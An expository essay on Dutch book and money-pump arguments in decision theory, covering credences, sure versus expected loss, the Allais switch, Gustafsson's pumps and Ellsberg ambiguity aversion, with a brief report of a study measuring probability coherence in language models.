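# Dutch books and money pumps when the parties' beliefs differ

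## How a Dutch book works, and where beliefs enter it

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person who takes it, that together lose money however the uncertain facts turn out. Philosophers use the idea to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability, because a person whose degrees of belief break those laws will find every bet in some such set acceptable. A money pump works on preferences in much the same way. A trader makes a series of swaps, welcomes each one, and ends with less than she could have kept for free. Nobody is sure where the name "Dutch book" comes from. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008), mentions a story about canny 17th-century Dutch merchants and actuaries, which he thinks is speculative, and finds the phrase in the literature by 1955.

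Suppose that once the trades are over, the bookmaker, meaning whoever offered the bets, tells the trader, "You lose whatever happens." She answers, "Not if your probabilities are wrong." Her answer is decisive against some sets of trades, but it fails against others because the bookmaker used no probabilities of his own to conclude that she loses. The two cases are easy to confuse because authors often describe the trades with stated probabilities (chances announced as part of the set-up), and readers rarely ask whether the trader believes them.

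### Credences and betting prices

A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently saw that bets tie these numbers to behaviour. Ramsey wrote about this in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability", and de Finetti began to publish on the subject in 1930. Ramsey thought of belief as something that guides what people do. In his crossroads example, as *The Next Swan* retells it, how far a traveller will go to check a route depends on how confident she is in it.

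Suppose a bet takes the form of a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. For someone with credence 0.8 in rain, the average payoff, weighted by her credences, is 0.8 × £1 + 0.2 × £0 = £0.80, so £0.80 is the most she should pay. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz instead infers her credence from the price, and compares the method to weighing an object on a balance. We raise the price until she is indifferent between buying and selling the ticket, and that price reveals her credence. De Finetti treated the price and the credence as the same thing.

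Ramsey mentioned only in passing that someone who breaks the laws of probability could have a book made against him. Vineberg (2022) reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* that philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by this. De Finetti published the first proof that such a book can be made. He called credences coherent if they are not open to a Dutch book. Credences turn out to be coherent in this sense exactly when they obey the probability axioms, so many writers now use "coherent" to mean simply that credences obey the axioms.

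A state is one complete way the uncertain facts may turn out. A single toss of a coin that must land heads or tails has two states.

### A coin priced at 0.6 and 0.7

The smallest worked example comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A trader has credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and credence 0.7 that it will land tails. Her numbers add up to 1.3, although the coin cannot do both. The bookmaker offers her a trade: she hands over 1 apple, and he gives her 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. She values this offer as she values any uncertain offer, weighting each payoff by her credence that she will get it:

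0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.48 + 0.56 = 1.04 apples.

That is more than the apple she gives up, so she accepts.

| State | She gives | She gets | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 apple | 0.8 apples | −0.2 apples |
| Tails | 1 apple | 0.8 apples | −0.2 apples |

By the trader's own method of valuing offers, this trade is worth taking, though she would presumably refuse it if she noticed that she gets 0.8 apples either way. The bookmaker can make the loss harder to spot by splitting the trade in two. He sells her a ticket that pays 0.8 apples on heads for 0.46 apples, and later a ticket that pays 0.8 apples on tails for 0.54. By her credences the tickets are worth 0.48 and 0.56, so each is a small bargain. She has now paid 1 apple for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out, so she will get back 0.8 apples.

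Credences that add up to less than 1 can lead a trader to refuse a certain gain. Yudkowsky has someone offer 1.1 apples on heads, 1.1 on tails and 1.1 if anything else happens, all in exchange for 1 apple. If the trader's credences in these three outcomes sum to 0.9, she values the offer at 0.99 apples and turns it down. Passing up a certain gain of 0.1 apples is foolish, but it leaves her no poorer than before. To turn this into a sure loss (ending worse off in every state than by refusing all the trades), the bookmaker needs her to sell as well as buy. If she sells three tickets that each pay 1 apple, one per outcome, at her own prices, she takes in 0.9 apples and pays out 1. Textbook versions of the argument therefore assume a trader who will take either side of a bet at one price. Yudkowsky admits that this is a bad policy in real life and treats it as shorthand for a longer argument,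 in which the trader only has to prefer more apples to fewer.

### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem generalizes the coin example. If someone's betting prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices makes her lose in every state. The axioms require that no credence fall below 0, that a claim which must be true get credence 1, and that for incompatible claims A and B the credence in "A or B" equal the credence in A plus the credence in B. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if her prices satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices makes her lose in every state.

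The proof is short when exactly one of two events, A and B, must happen. The trader will buy or sell any number of tickets at price *a* that pay 1 apple if A happens, and any number at price *b* that pay 1 apple if B happens. Neither price can safely be negative, because a trader who prices A at −0.1 will pay someone 0.1 apples to take a ticket on A and will owe another apple if A happens.

If *a* + *b* is more than 1, the bookmaker sells her one ticket of each kind. She pays *a* + *b* and collects 1, so she loses *a* + *b* − 1 in both states. If *a* + *b* is less than 1, he buys one ticket of each kind from her. She collects *a* + *b* and pays out 1, so she loses 1 − (*a* + *b*) in both states.

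For the converse, suppose *a* + *b* = 1, with neither price negative, and let her hold any combination at all: *x* tickets on A and *y* tickets on B, where a negative number stands for tickets she has sold. She has paid *xa* + *yb* in total. If A happens her net result is *x* − (*xa* + *yb*), and if B happens it is *y* − (*xa* + *yb*). Take the average of the two results, with *a* and *b* as the weights:

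*a*[*x* − (*xa* + *yb*)] + *b*[*y* − (*xa* + *yb*)] = (*ax* + *by*) − (*a* + *b*)(*xa* + *yb*) = 0.

Two negative numbers cannot average to zero. So in at least one state she does not lose, and the bookmaker has no Dutch book.

The weights in that last step are the trader's own prices, but they are used only in the proof. The conclusion, that some state leaves her no worse off, contains no probabilities. Schwarz gives the general version of the argument. If a coherent trader buys only what she thinks is worth the price, each transaction has an expected payoff of zero or more by her own credences. The expected payoff of the whole collection is the sum of these expected payoffs, so it is also zero or more. This would be impossible if the collection lost money in every state.

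He also gives an example for the addition rule. A trader has credence 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B, which are incompatible, but only 0.5 in "A or B". She will buy £1 tickets on A and on B for £0.40 and £0.20, and sell a £1 ticket on "A or B" for £0.50. If either claim is true, she collects £1 and pays £1. If both are false, no ticket pays. Either way, she loses £0.10. She has in effect bought a ticket for £0.60 and sold the same ticket for £0.50 without noticing.

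Hájek points out that the Dutch book argument has no force without the converse, because exposure to Dutch books counts against incoherence only if coherence offers some protection. Anyone who violates the axioms will also die one day, but that is no reason to obey them, since those who obey them die too. The protection can fail when there are infinitely many bets. Hájek retells a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them without penalty, but eating infinitely many will get her expelled from the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. For each piece taken singly, she does better to eat it, yet if she eats them all she is expelled, even though she has made no mistake about probability.

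The theorem also doesn't determine which coherent numbers the trader should adopt. A trader who starts at 0.6 and 0.7 can avoid a Dutch book by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, or to 0.3 and 0.7, even though both pairs are inaccurate if the coin is fair.

### Where beliefs enter

Beliefs enter these examples at two points. First, the trader's credences determine which trades she accepts. Second, judging whether the result is a loss may require someone's probabilities, which could be the trader's, the bookmaker's, or ones given in the example. The opening disagreement between the bookmaker and the trader is about whether the result is a loss, though it can easily be mistaken for one about why she accepted the trades.

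When the trader accepts the bets, the bookmaker's beliefs don't affect whether she loses. Hájek remarks that he could be a bumbling idiot or a kindly benefactor who offers the losing combination of bets by accident, and she would still lose. Knowing more than the trader doesn't help him build a Dutch book either. Suppose he has arranged for the coin to land tails and sells her a £1 ticket on heads for £0.55. Given what he knows, she is certain to lose £0.55. But she would have gained £0.45 if the coin had landed heads, so the ticket does not lose in every state. He has taken advantage of better information, which he could do even if her beliefs were coherent.

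The link between credences and acceptance is weaker than the textbook version of the argument assumes. People do not value money in proportion to its amount. In an example Schwarz borrows from Brian Skyrms, a traveller with £1.50 needs £1.70 for the bus home. A stranger offers to take the £1.50 and toss a coin, paying £1.70 on heads and nothing on tails. The bet returns £0.85 on average, but she may do well to accept it, because £1.50 will not get her home. Her betting price reflects her need for the bus as much as her credence in heads. The split version of the coin book also relies on what Hájek calls the package principle, the assumption that a collection of bets is worth to the trader the sum of what each is worth alone. A trader with incoherent credences may still decline the second ticket if she takes into account the one she already holds.

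An incoherent trader can decline every bet, and most people never meet a bookmaker who is trying to exploit them. She might even profit. The trader with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 would sell the two 0.8-apple tickets at her own prices for a total of 1.04 apples and pay out 0.8, gaining 0.24 however the coin lands. The Dutch book argument is therefore a poor way to predict whether someone will lose money. Ramsey and de Finetti both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the certain loss is evidence that something is wrong with the credences.

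Schwarz uses a thought experiment to argue that accepting a Dutch book can show a person's beliefs to be irrational. He imagines a counterpart to the incoherent person who has exactly the same beliefs but cares only about money, values each pound equally and always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. The counterpart will accept a Dutch book, and it is irrational for someone who wants only money to choose a certain and avoidable loss. Her desires are odd but consistent, and she acts on them correctly, so the fault must lie in her beliefs, which the original person shares. Schwarz concedes that many of the assumptions are open to challenge. But the argument has an advantage when the parties' beliefs differ, because it uses only the credences of the person under criticism and the loss is certain, so she cannot reply that her critic has misjudged the odds.

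### Three kinds of loss

That last step requires the right kind of loss. Authors use "loss" for at least three results, which differ in how much the parties have to agree on.

| Result | Probabilities it relies on | Can the trader answer "your probabilities are wrong"? |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss: worse off in every state | None | No |
| Same prospect minus a fee | Chances that make the starting and final holdings equivalent | Yes, if she rejects those chances |
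| Expected loss: worse off on average | One named set of probabilities | Yes, unless the probabilities are her own |

The coin book is a sure loss. If *p* is the true chance of heads, or anyone's credence in heads, the average result of the trade is *p* × (−0.2) + (1 − *p*) × (−0.2) = −0.2, whatever the value of *p*. The bookmaker may think the coin fair, the trader may think it loaded towards tails, and a bystander may have no opinion, but all three must agree that the trader ends up 0.2 apples down.

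This holds even if the size of the loss depends on the outcome. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, with a story added here, a trader has credence 0.6 in rain, 0.7 in a cancelled match given rain, and 0.2 in rain together with a cancelled match. To be coherent, the last figure would have to be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The bookmaker sells her ten $1 tickets on rain for $6, and ten $1 tickets on cancellation for $7, which he refunds if it stays dry. He buys ten $1 tickets on rain and cancellation together from her for $2. If it stays dry, she loses $4. If it rains, she loses $1, whether or not the match goes ahead. Other parties must therefore agree that she will lose, whatever probability they give to rain, but one who puts rain at 0.9 expects an average loss of $1.30, and one who puts it at 0.1 expects $3.70.

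A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Suppose the trader begins with a ticket that pays 1 apple if a coin lands heads. She makes a series of swaps, each of which appeals to her, and ends with a ticket that pays 1 apple if a die shows an even number, having paid 0.01 apples in fees. If the story states that both chances are one half, she started and finished with the same prospect, a half chance of an apple, and paid the fees for nothing. But she does not lose in every state. If the coin lands tails and the die shows an even number, she is 0.99 apples better off than if she had not traded. And if she believes the die will show an even number with probability 0.6, the two tickets are different prospects by her beliefs, and she expects the swaps to gain her 0.09 apples after fees.

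It would be different if she had ended up with the same ticket she started with. Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with mushroom, she pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then switches to onion and back to mushroom for free. She now has the slice she started with and a penny less. The trades don't depend on chance, so she can't defend them by disagreeing about the odds. When someone alleges a money pump, it is therefore worth asking whether the trader got back the same thing or only something with the same announced odds.

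An expected loss is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on whose credences are used to calculate it. Suppose a trader with credence 0.6 in heads pays 0.55 apples for a ticket that pays 1 apple on heads. By her credences, she gains 0.05 apples on average. By the credences of a bookmaker who thinks the coin is fair, she loses 0.05. She can reject his claim that she loses because she thinks he is wrong about the coin. She could not dispute a sure loss this way, since it does not depend on the probability of heads. A sure loss is still not the worst thing that can happen to someone. Hájek notes that it is better to lose a penny for certain than to run a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

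Because a Dutch book guarantees a loss whatever happens, researchers can test for incoherence before anyone knows the right answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three language models for probabilities in 30 forecasting scenarios. Ten paired an event with its negation, ten used nested thresholds, and ten put the same question in two wordings. In separate chats, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to anyone else winning. Buying both tickets at those prices would cost 1.05 and pay 1, whoever wins. With separate chats, violation rates passed 50% for almost every combination of model and coherence rule. Within a single dialogue, they fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B-it. The researchers counted any discrepancy, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness,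 so noise may account for part of the higher rate. Separate chats may also be more like two people with different credences than one person with incoherent credences.

### What the parties must still agree on

A sure loss doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is, but it does depend on how the situation is described, and a trader can dispute the description, most obviously the list of possible states. Suppose her credences are 0.45 in heads and 0.45 in tails. A bookmaker who recognises only those two states calls her incoherent, buys a 1-apple ticket on each from her for a total of 0.9 apples, and says she must pay out 1. She replies that the coin may land on its edge, to which she gives a credence of 0.1. In that case she keeps the 0.9 apples and pays nothing. If the coin can land on its edge, her credences are coherent and the bets were not a Dutch book. Yudkowsky's third ticket, on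 "anything else", covers this possibility.

The possibility that the coin lands on its edge doesn't help the trader with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails, because she would have given up her apple and neither ticket would pay its 0.8. To avoid a sure loss, she would need a possible outcome in which both tickets pay. There would be one if the tickets were about two different tosses, and nothing is wrong with having credences of 0.6 in heads on Monday and 0.7 in tails on Tuesday.

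Whether a loss is sure depends on which states are on the list, and a person who knows more will list fewer. A bookmaker who has already seen tails lists only that state, so by his list anyone who pays for a ticket on heads suffers a "sure" loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as a threat to the converse theorem, since a perfectly coherent person could lose in this way. One remedy it gives is to count a loss as sure only if it does not depend on contingent facts. For practical purposes, the list must include every state that the trader has not ruled out. Even that is not quite enough when the uncertainty is about logic or mathematics. A person with credence 0.5 in a theorem that nobody has yet proved would lose in every state by selling a ticket on it for half its payoff, but her credence may still be the sensible response to her evidence.

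The parties must also agree about the payoffs. Both must expect the bookmaker to honour the tickets, and the trader must prefer more apples to fewer. The second condition is much weaker than valuing each apple equally. The traveller at the bus stop does not value each pound equally, which makes it hard to infer her credences from prices, but she would still be worse off with less money in every state.

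Finally, making the bet must not affect whether the proposition is true. Schwarz is confident that he will buy no bets today, yet he would be foolish to pay even £0.10 for a £1 ticket on that claim, because buying the ticket makes the claim false. He calls a proposition stable if the bettor's credences make it independent of whether she buys or sells any particular bets, and he links credence to price only for stable propositions. Influence would hardly matter for the coin book taken alone, since the trader loses 0.2 apples whether the coin lands heads or tails. But if she already owned something valuable that paid only on heads, and believed that buying the bets made heads more likely, a loss of 0.2 in each state would no longer prove that she should have refused them.

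## The Allais switch: a money pump built on stated probabilities

The trader who priced heads at 0.6 and tails at 0.7 had incoherent credences. A trader with coherent credences can still lose money because of how she weighs chances against prizes. The standard example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1952 surveyed people with good training in probability about hypothetical gambles. According to EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Allais paradox*, their answers routinely violated the axioms of expected utility theory. Under that theory, each outcome has a utility, a number for how much a person values it, and she should pick the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

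### Two choices between gambles

Yudkowsky adapts Allais's gambles so that the arithmetic is easy.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the certain million in the first choice (1A) and the larger prize in the second (2B). Each choice looks sensible on its own. A sure million is a lot to risk, and someone who will probably win nothing anyway may feel that a 45% chance is hardly worse than a 50% chance.

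No assignment of utilities fits both answers. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility 1, and $5 million utility *v*, which need not be 5 because the fifth million may matter much less to her than the first. Preferring 1A to 1B requires 1 > 0.9*v*, so *v* must be below 10/9. Preferring 2B to 2A requires 0.45*v* > 0.5, so *v* must be above 10/9. Yudkowsky's practical advice follows from this threshold: take B both times if another $4 million would improve your life by at least one-ninth as much as the first million would, and A both times if not.

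The conflict arises because choice 2 is built from choice 1. She plays choice 1 if a fair coin lands tails and gets nothing if it lands heads. Option 1A then becomes a 50% chance of $1 million, which is 2A, and option 1B becomes a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance of $5 million, which is 2B. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, if she prefers X to Y, she should also prefer "X with probability *p*, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability *p*, otherwise Z", whatever Z is. Here Z is nothing and *p* is one half.

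In Yudkowsky's account, separate groups answer the two questions, so no individual has yet been shown to hold both preferences. But if everyone were consistent and the groups were alike, the share choosing 1A would equal the share choosing 2A. If 60% choose 1A in one group and 60% choose 2B in the other, at least 20% of people like them must hold the conflicting pair of preferences, assuming they all take the stated chances at face value.

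### A penny each way

Yudkowsky turns the conflict into a loss using a switch with two settings, A and B, which starts at A. In one minute the bookmaker will toss a coin. On heads the trader gets nothing, and on tails she plays the option from choice 1 that the switch is set to.

Before the toss, she sees herself as facing choice 2. With the switch at A, she has a 50% chance of $1 million; with it at B, she would have a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails, and she now faces choice 1 with the switch at B. She would rather have the million for certain, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

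| Coin | If she never touches the switch | What she ends with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Nothing | Nothing, less 1 cent | −1 cent |
| Tails | $1 million | $1 million, less 2 cents | −2 cents |

This is a sure loss in the strict sense. The table contains no probabilities, so she can't dispute the loss by saying that the coin is biased or that the 90% is wrong. The 90% gamble never takes place, because she moves the switch back to A before it would be played. Her beliefs affect only whether she pays the pennies.

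The loss is small and does not repeat by itself. Stuart Armstrong, in *Money pumping*, distinguishes a strong money pump, which returns the trader to exactly where she started, from a weak one, in which a lottery is resolved along the way. Intransitive preferences, such as the diner's taste in pizza, allow a strong pump, which the bookmaker can run again at once. Violations of independence allow only a weak one, so once the coin has landed, the bookmaker needs a new coin and another million dollars at stake before he can collect two more cents.

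### If she does not believe the numbers

Suppose the trader maximises expected utility but has her own opinion of the chances. She gives probability *p* to tails and *q* to winning the $5 million if she plays 1B. The pennies are too small to affect the comparison, so we ignore them.

Before the toss, the switch at A is worth *p* × 1 to her and the switch at B is worth *p* × *q* × *v*, so she prefers B if *pqv* > *p*. As long as tails is possible, she can divide both sides by *p*, which leaves *qv* > 1. After tails, A is worth 1 and B is worth *qv*, so she prefers A if *qv* < 1. Her opinion of the coin therefore affects neither preference. To pay both pennies, she would need *qv* to be both above and below 1, which is impossible. So whatever she thinks of the bookmaker's figures, she will not pay twice if she maximises expected utility with fixed beliefs about the two draws.

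She can't escape this by treating the coin as a clue. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the bookmaker is a cheat, and that a cheat would make sure of heads. When she sees tails, she concludes that he is honest and raises her probability of winning 1B to the announced 90%. But the probability that mattered before the toss was already her probability of winning *given tails*, because she plays 1B only in that case. With *v* = 1.5, the switch at B is worth 1/3 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.45 to her before the toss, against 0.33 at A, so she pays the first penny. After tails, B is worth 1.35 and A is worth 1, so she leaves the switch at B. She has paid one penny and has a real chance of $5 million.

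Disbelief can completely explain the questionnaire answers, however. Suppose again that *v* = 1.5, and that she thinks the stated 90% is really 60% but accepts the other three figures.

| Option | Chance she believes | Utility of the prize | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 60% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2A | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2B | 45% | 1.5 | 0.675 |

She gives the two popular answers without breaking any axiom, because her 2B is not a coin toss between her 1B and nothing. That toss would have a 30% chance of winning. If she is offered the switch, B is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.45 before the toss, which is less than the 0.5 she already has, so she keeps her penny.

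She makes the same choices if she distrusts every draw equally, which may seem less odd than doubting one announced figure and accepting the rest. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the bookmaker will rig any draw against her, her chances of winning the uncertain options fall by a third, to 60%, 33% and 30%, while the certain million stays certain because it involves no draw. Her expected utilities are then 1 and 0.9 in the first choice, and 0.33 and 0.45 in the second, so she again chooses 1A and 2B.

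The statistician Joseph Kadane proposed an explanation of this kind in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* (1992). He points out that the probabilities in expected utility theory are the decision maker's own, so if she gives some probability to strategic behaviour by the person making the offers, Allais's results are no paradox. It is less clear how many real answers this explains. Allais's gambles were hypothetical, and a person who is asked to suppose that the chance is 90% has nobody to fear. But people may apply caution learned from real offers to imaginary ones, and we can't tell from the two answers alone whether they did.

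Even though *p* cancels, whether the pump works on someone who gives the Allais answers can depend on what she believes about the coin. The cancelling happens in an expected-utility calculation, and the pump is aimed at people who do not choose that way. For example, a trader who puts extra weight on certainty and thinks the coin is almost sure to land tails sees, before the toss, a 99% chance of $1 million against an 89.1% chance of $5 million. That is nearly choice 1, and she may well leave the switch at A. So the bookmaker needs her to believe something close to the stated numbers to get her first penny. Once she has paid both pennies, he can show that she has lost two cents whatever she believes about the coin.

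### What Gustafsson assumes

Philosophers who use money pumps to defend expected utility theory try to state in advance everything the trader believes. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the conclusions of these arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has the fullest recent list of such assumptions.

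In Gustafsson's framework, preferences hold between prospects, and a final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect includes its probabilities, so whether she believes them has to be settled before the argument starts. If she thinks that an announced 90% is really 60%, she faces a different prospect, and an argument about the announced one doesn't apply to her. This is a reasonable way to set up a theory of preference, but it means that nobody can infer a violation of independence from questionnaire answers alone.

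He also requires that the agent know the whole decision problem in advance, including any trades she will be offered later. The exploiter may not rely on knowledge the agent lacks, since losing to someone who knows more doesn't necessarily show irrationality. The switch as Yudkowsky describes it doesn't meet this standard, because he tells the trader about the coin but doesn't mention the chance to move the switch back until the coin has landed.

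The trader has another possible defence, which rests on how a final outcome is defined and does not require disbelief. She may say that ending up with nothing is worse when she has just turned down a certain million. Suppose this regret lowers her utility by 4 units, with *v* still at 1.5. Then 1B is worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.95, so she takes 1A, and in the second choice, where she gives up no certainty, she takes 2B. At the switch she would expect the same regret if the coin landed tails and 1B then lost. Setting B is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 before the toss, and she stays at A.

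Gustafsson limits this defence by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Without such a rule, a person could excuse any series of choices by describing the outcomes in more detail. Yudkowsky allows that feelings about certainty may have value, but doubts that a minute's comfort is worth much when millions of dollars are at stake. He also considers the excuse that certainty helps with planning, and replies that the trader can't plan much in the minute before the toss.

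### Seeing the second penny coming

If the trader knows the whole scheme in advance, she knows that if she moves the switch to B and the coin lands tails, she will pay to move it back. Her first penny would then buy nothing, so she keeps it. Dougherty calls this the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump*. He discusses it for cyclic preferences like the diner's, where a person who foresees the whole cycle of trades can likewise refuse the first. If foresight is enough to protect the trader, the pump gives her no reason to change her preferences.

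Gustafsson replies with a pump that works because the agent looks ahead. Adapted to the switch, the pump starts with the switch at B. The bookmaker tells the agent that she may move it to A for free if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, he also offers to lock it at B for a penny.

She works backwards. After tails she would prefer the certain million, so she would move the switch to A. If she declines the lock, she has in effect a 50% chance of $1 million, which is 2A. If she buys it, she has a 45% chance of $5 million, which is 2B, less a penny. She prefers 2B to 2A by more than a penny, so she buys the lock.

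She could have had 2B for free by declining the lock and then not using the switch. Compared with that plan, she is 1 cent worse off whether the coin lands heads, it lands tails and 1B wins, or it lands tails and 1B loses, so the loss is again the same whatever the true chances. An expected-utility maximiser with her own *p* and *q* would not pay here either, because she would want the lock only if *qv* were above 1 and would need it only if *qv* were below 1.

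This pump does need one belief, the trader's belief about what she herself will do after tails. She expects to abandon the plan that would have saved her the penny. The lock does not leave her worse off in every state than she would actually have been without it, because with it she may win $5 million on tails where she would otherwise have settled for $1 million. Gustafsson discusses the objection that a plan she can't make her later self carry out was never available to her. He agrees that her first choice may be rational, given her preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves because they make the free plan one that she can't rely on.

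To work backwards through a longer pump, the trader has to predict what she would do after making an irrational choice. Dougherty explains that such a choice may give her reason to stop trusting herself. The lock avoids this problem because she has no more choices to make once she has bought it, so she only has to trust her own rationality at points she could reach without making a mistake.

A trader can also avoid the pump by sticking to a plan. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) defends the Allais answers as rational and takes up the idea of resolute choice from the philosopher Edward McClennen. A resolute trader picks the best overall plan before the toss and carries it out, even when she would choose differently if deciding afresh. She declines the lock, sees tails, and leaves the switch at B because that was her plan, so she pays nothing. The essay at first claimed that a trader who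 merely predicts her later choices is safe too. This was corrected after Thornley pointed out that such a trader can end up paying for something she could have kept for free.

Resolute choice stops the pump, but it requires the trader to deny Gustafsson's assumption that the rational status of an option depends only on what can still happen. After tails, she is choosing between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million. If she had been offered that choice on its own, she would have taken the million. She turns it down now because the coin might have landed heads. The disagreement about Allais is then about whether possibilities that she knows did not come true should affect what she does next, and it has little to do with odds.

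### A pump for which the coin must be fair

In Allais's original version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. People commonly choose the certain million in the first and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Gustafsson has a separate pump for preferences of this form, in which the trader's opinion of the coin does matter.

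The bookmaker tosses a coin to decide which of two unpopular gambles she gets. On heads she gets the 11% chance of $1 million, which he offers to swap for the 10% chance of $5 million. On tails she gets the three-way gamble, which he offers to swap for the certain million. He charges the same small fee for either swap, and she would accept either. Looking ahead, she compares her overall chances with and without the swaps.

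| Her probability of heads | Swaps | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Refuse both | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| 50% | Accept both | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| 60% | Refuse both | 4% | 42.2% | 53.8% |
| 60% | Accept both | 6% | 40% | 54% |

If she thinks the coin is fair, the swaps cost her a fee and leave her with the same chances she began with. She will pay a smaller fee before the toss to avoid the offers, even though she could decline them for free. If she thinks heads has a 60% chance, the swaps give her a different prospect with a better chance of the top prize, and she may think they are worth the money. If so, she has no reason to pay in advance, and the bookmaker can't say she bought back what she already had.

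When she does pay in advance, she takes a sure loss, because she is worse off in every state than if she had kept the original gambles. But she pays only because she thinks the swaps would leave her with the same chances. Gustafsson can stipulate a fair coin because his prospects have stated probabilities. A bookmaker using the pump on a real person would have to persuade her that the coin is fair.

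### When nobody states the chances

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which some of the probabilities are unknown. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. The same people prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow.

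If someone just wants the best chance of $100, no coherent credences explain both preferences. The first requires more credence in red than in black. The second requires the reverse, because yellow wins either way and its probability cancels. People prefer red and "black or yellow" because they know those chances, one third and two thirds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

Kadane applies his explanation here too. Suppose a person suspects that the urn's owner fills it after hearing which bet she wants, and so expects only 20 black balls if she bets on black and only 20 yellow balls if she bets on red or yellow. Her chances of winning are then 20 in 90 and 50 in 90 with the two unpopular bets, and 30 in 90 and 60 in 90 with the popular ones, so she is right to prefer the popular bets. This explanation requires that her choice of bet affect what is in the urn, or that the owner guess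 her choice beforehand. If the urn was sealed before anyone thought of the bets, she needs another defence.

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that if a bettor stakes a fixed fraction *f* of her wealth, it grows more slowly on average over the possible urns than it would with a known chance of winning equal to the urns' average, because the growth rate is a concave function of the chance. But the paper's formula for that rate, *p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*), is linear in *p*, so averaging over the urns gives exactly the growth rate at the average chance, and there is no disadvantage. The paper also points out that knowing the chance helps a bettor decide how much to stake. That is true of someone who bets repeatedly and chooses her stakes, but Ellsberg's bettor has one draw and a fixed prize.

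Ellsberg denied that an ambiguity-averse person would be "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that she would. They use no probabilities in their argument and represent a bet as a list of what it pays in each state.

One of their examples has two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the mix in the second is unknown. Someone draws one ball from each. For either color, the trader would rather have a $100 ticket on that color from the first urn than from the second.

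Now suppose she will learn whether the two balls match in colour. If they match, the two red tickets pay in exactly the same cases, so she has no reason to prefer one to the other. The same goes for the two black tickets. If the balls differ, exactly one of them is red, and she must find one of the red tickets at least as good as the other. If she finds the red ticket on the unknown urn at least as good, she will lose her preference for the known urn when betting on red, whichever answer she gets. Suppose instead that she finds the red ticket on the known urn at least as good. When the colours differ, each red ticket pays exactly when the black ticket on the other urn does, so she must also find the black ticket on the unknown urn at least as good as the black ticket on the known one. She will then lose her preference for the known urn when betting on black, whichever answer she gets. Either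 way, she can predict now that she will drop one of her preferences.

Elga and Gustafsson use that prediction to get the trader to pay. Suppose the preference she will lose is the one about red. She holds the red ticket on the known urn, which carries a 1-cent charge. The bookmaker will announce whether the balls match and then let her exchange it for the red ticket on the unknown urn, which carries no charge. She knows that she will accept, because by then she will think the second ticket at least as good as hers, even ignoring the charge on hers. At present, though, she prefers the known urn by more than 2 cents, so she pays another cent to cancel the announcement and the exchange. Whatever the colours of the balls, she ends up 1 cent worse off than if she had listened to the announcement and refused the exchange, since she would then have kept the same ticket without paying the extra cent.

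Neither party has named a chance for the unknown urn, so the trader can't answer that the bookmaker has got it wrong. She can still reject one of the assumptions about how she chooses:

- Her preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after she learns something, and she does not change her mind about how good the outcomes are.
- Once she has learned something, she compares bets only by what they pay in the states that remain possible. Elga and Gustafsson call this Learning Elimination.
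- Adding a small enough charge to a bet makes it worse without reversing her preference for it over a less preferred bet.
- She knows the whole set-up, and takes account of what she will rationally choose later.

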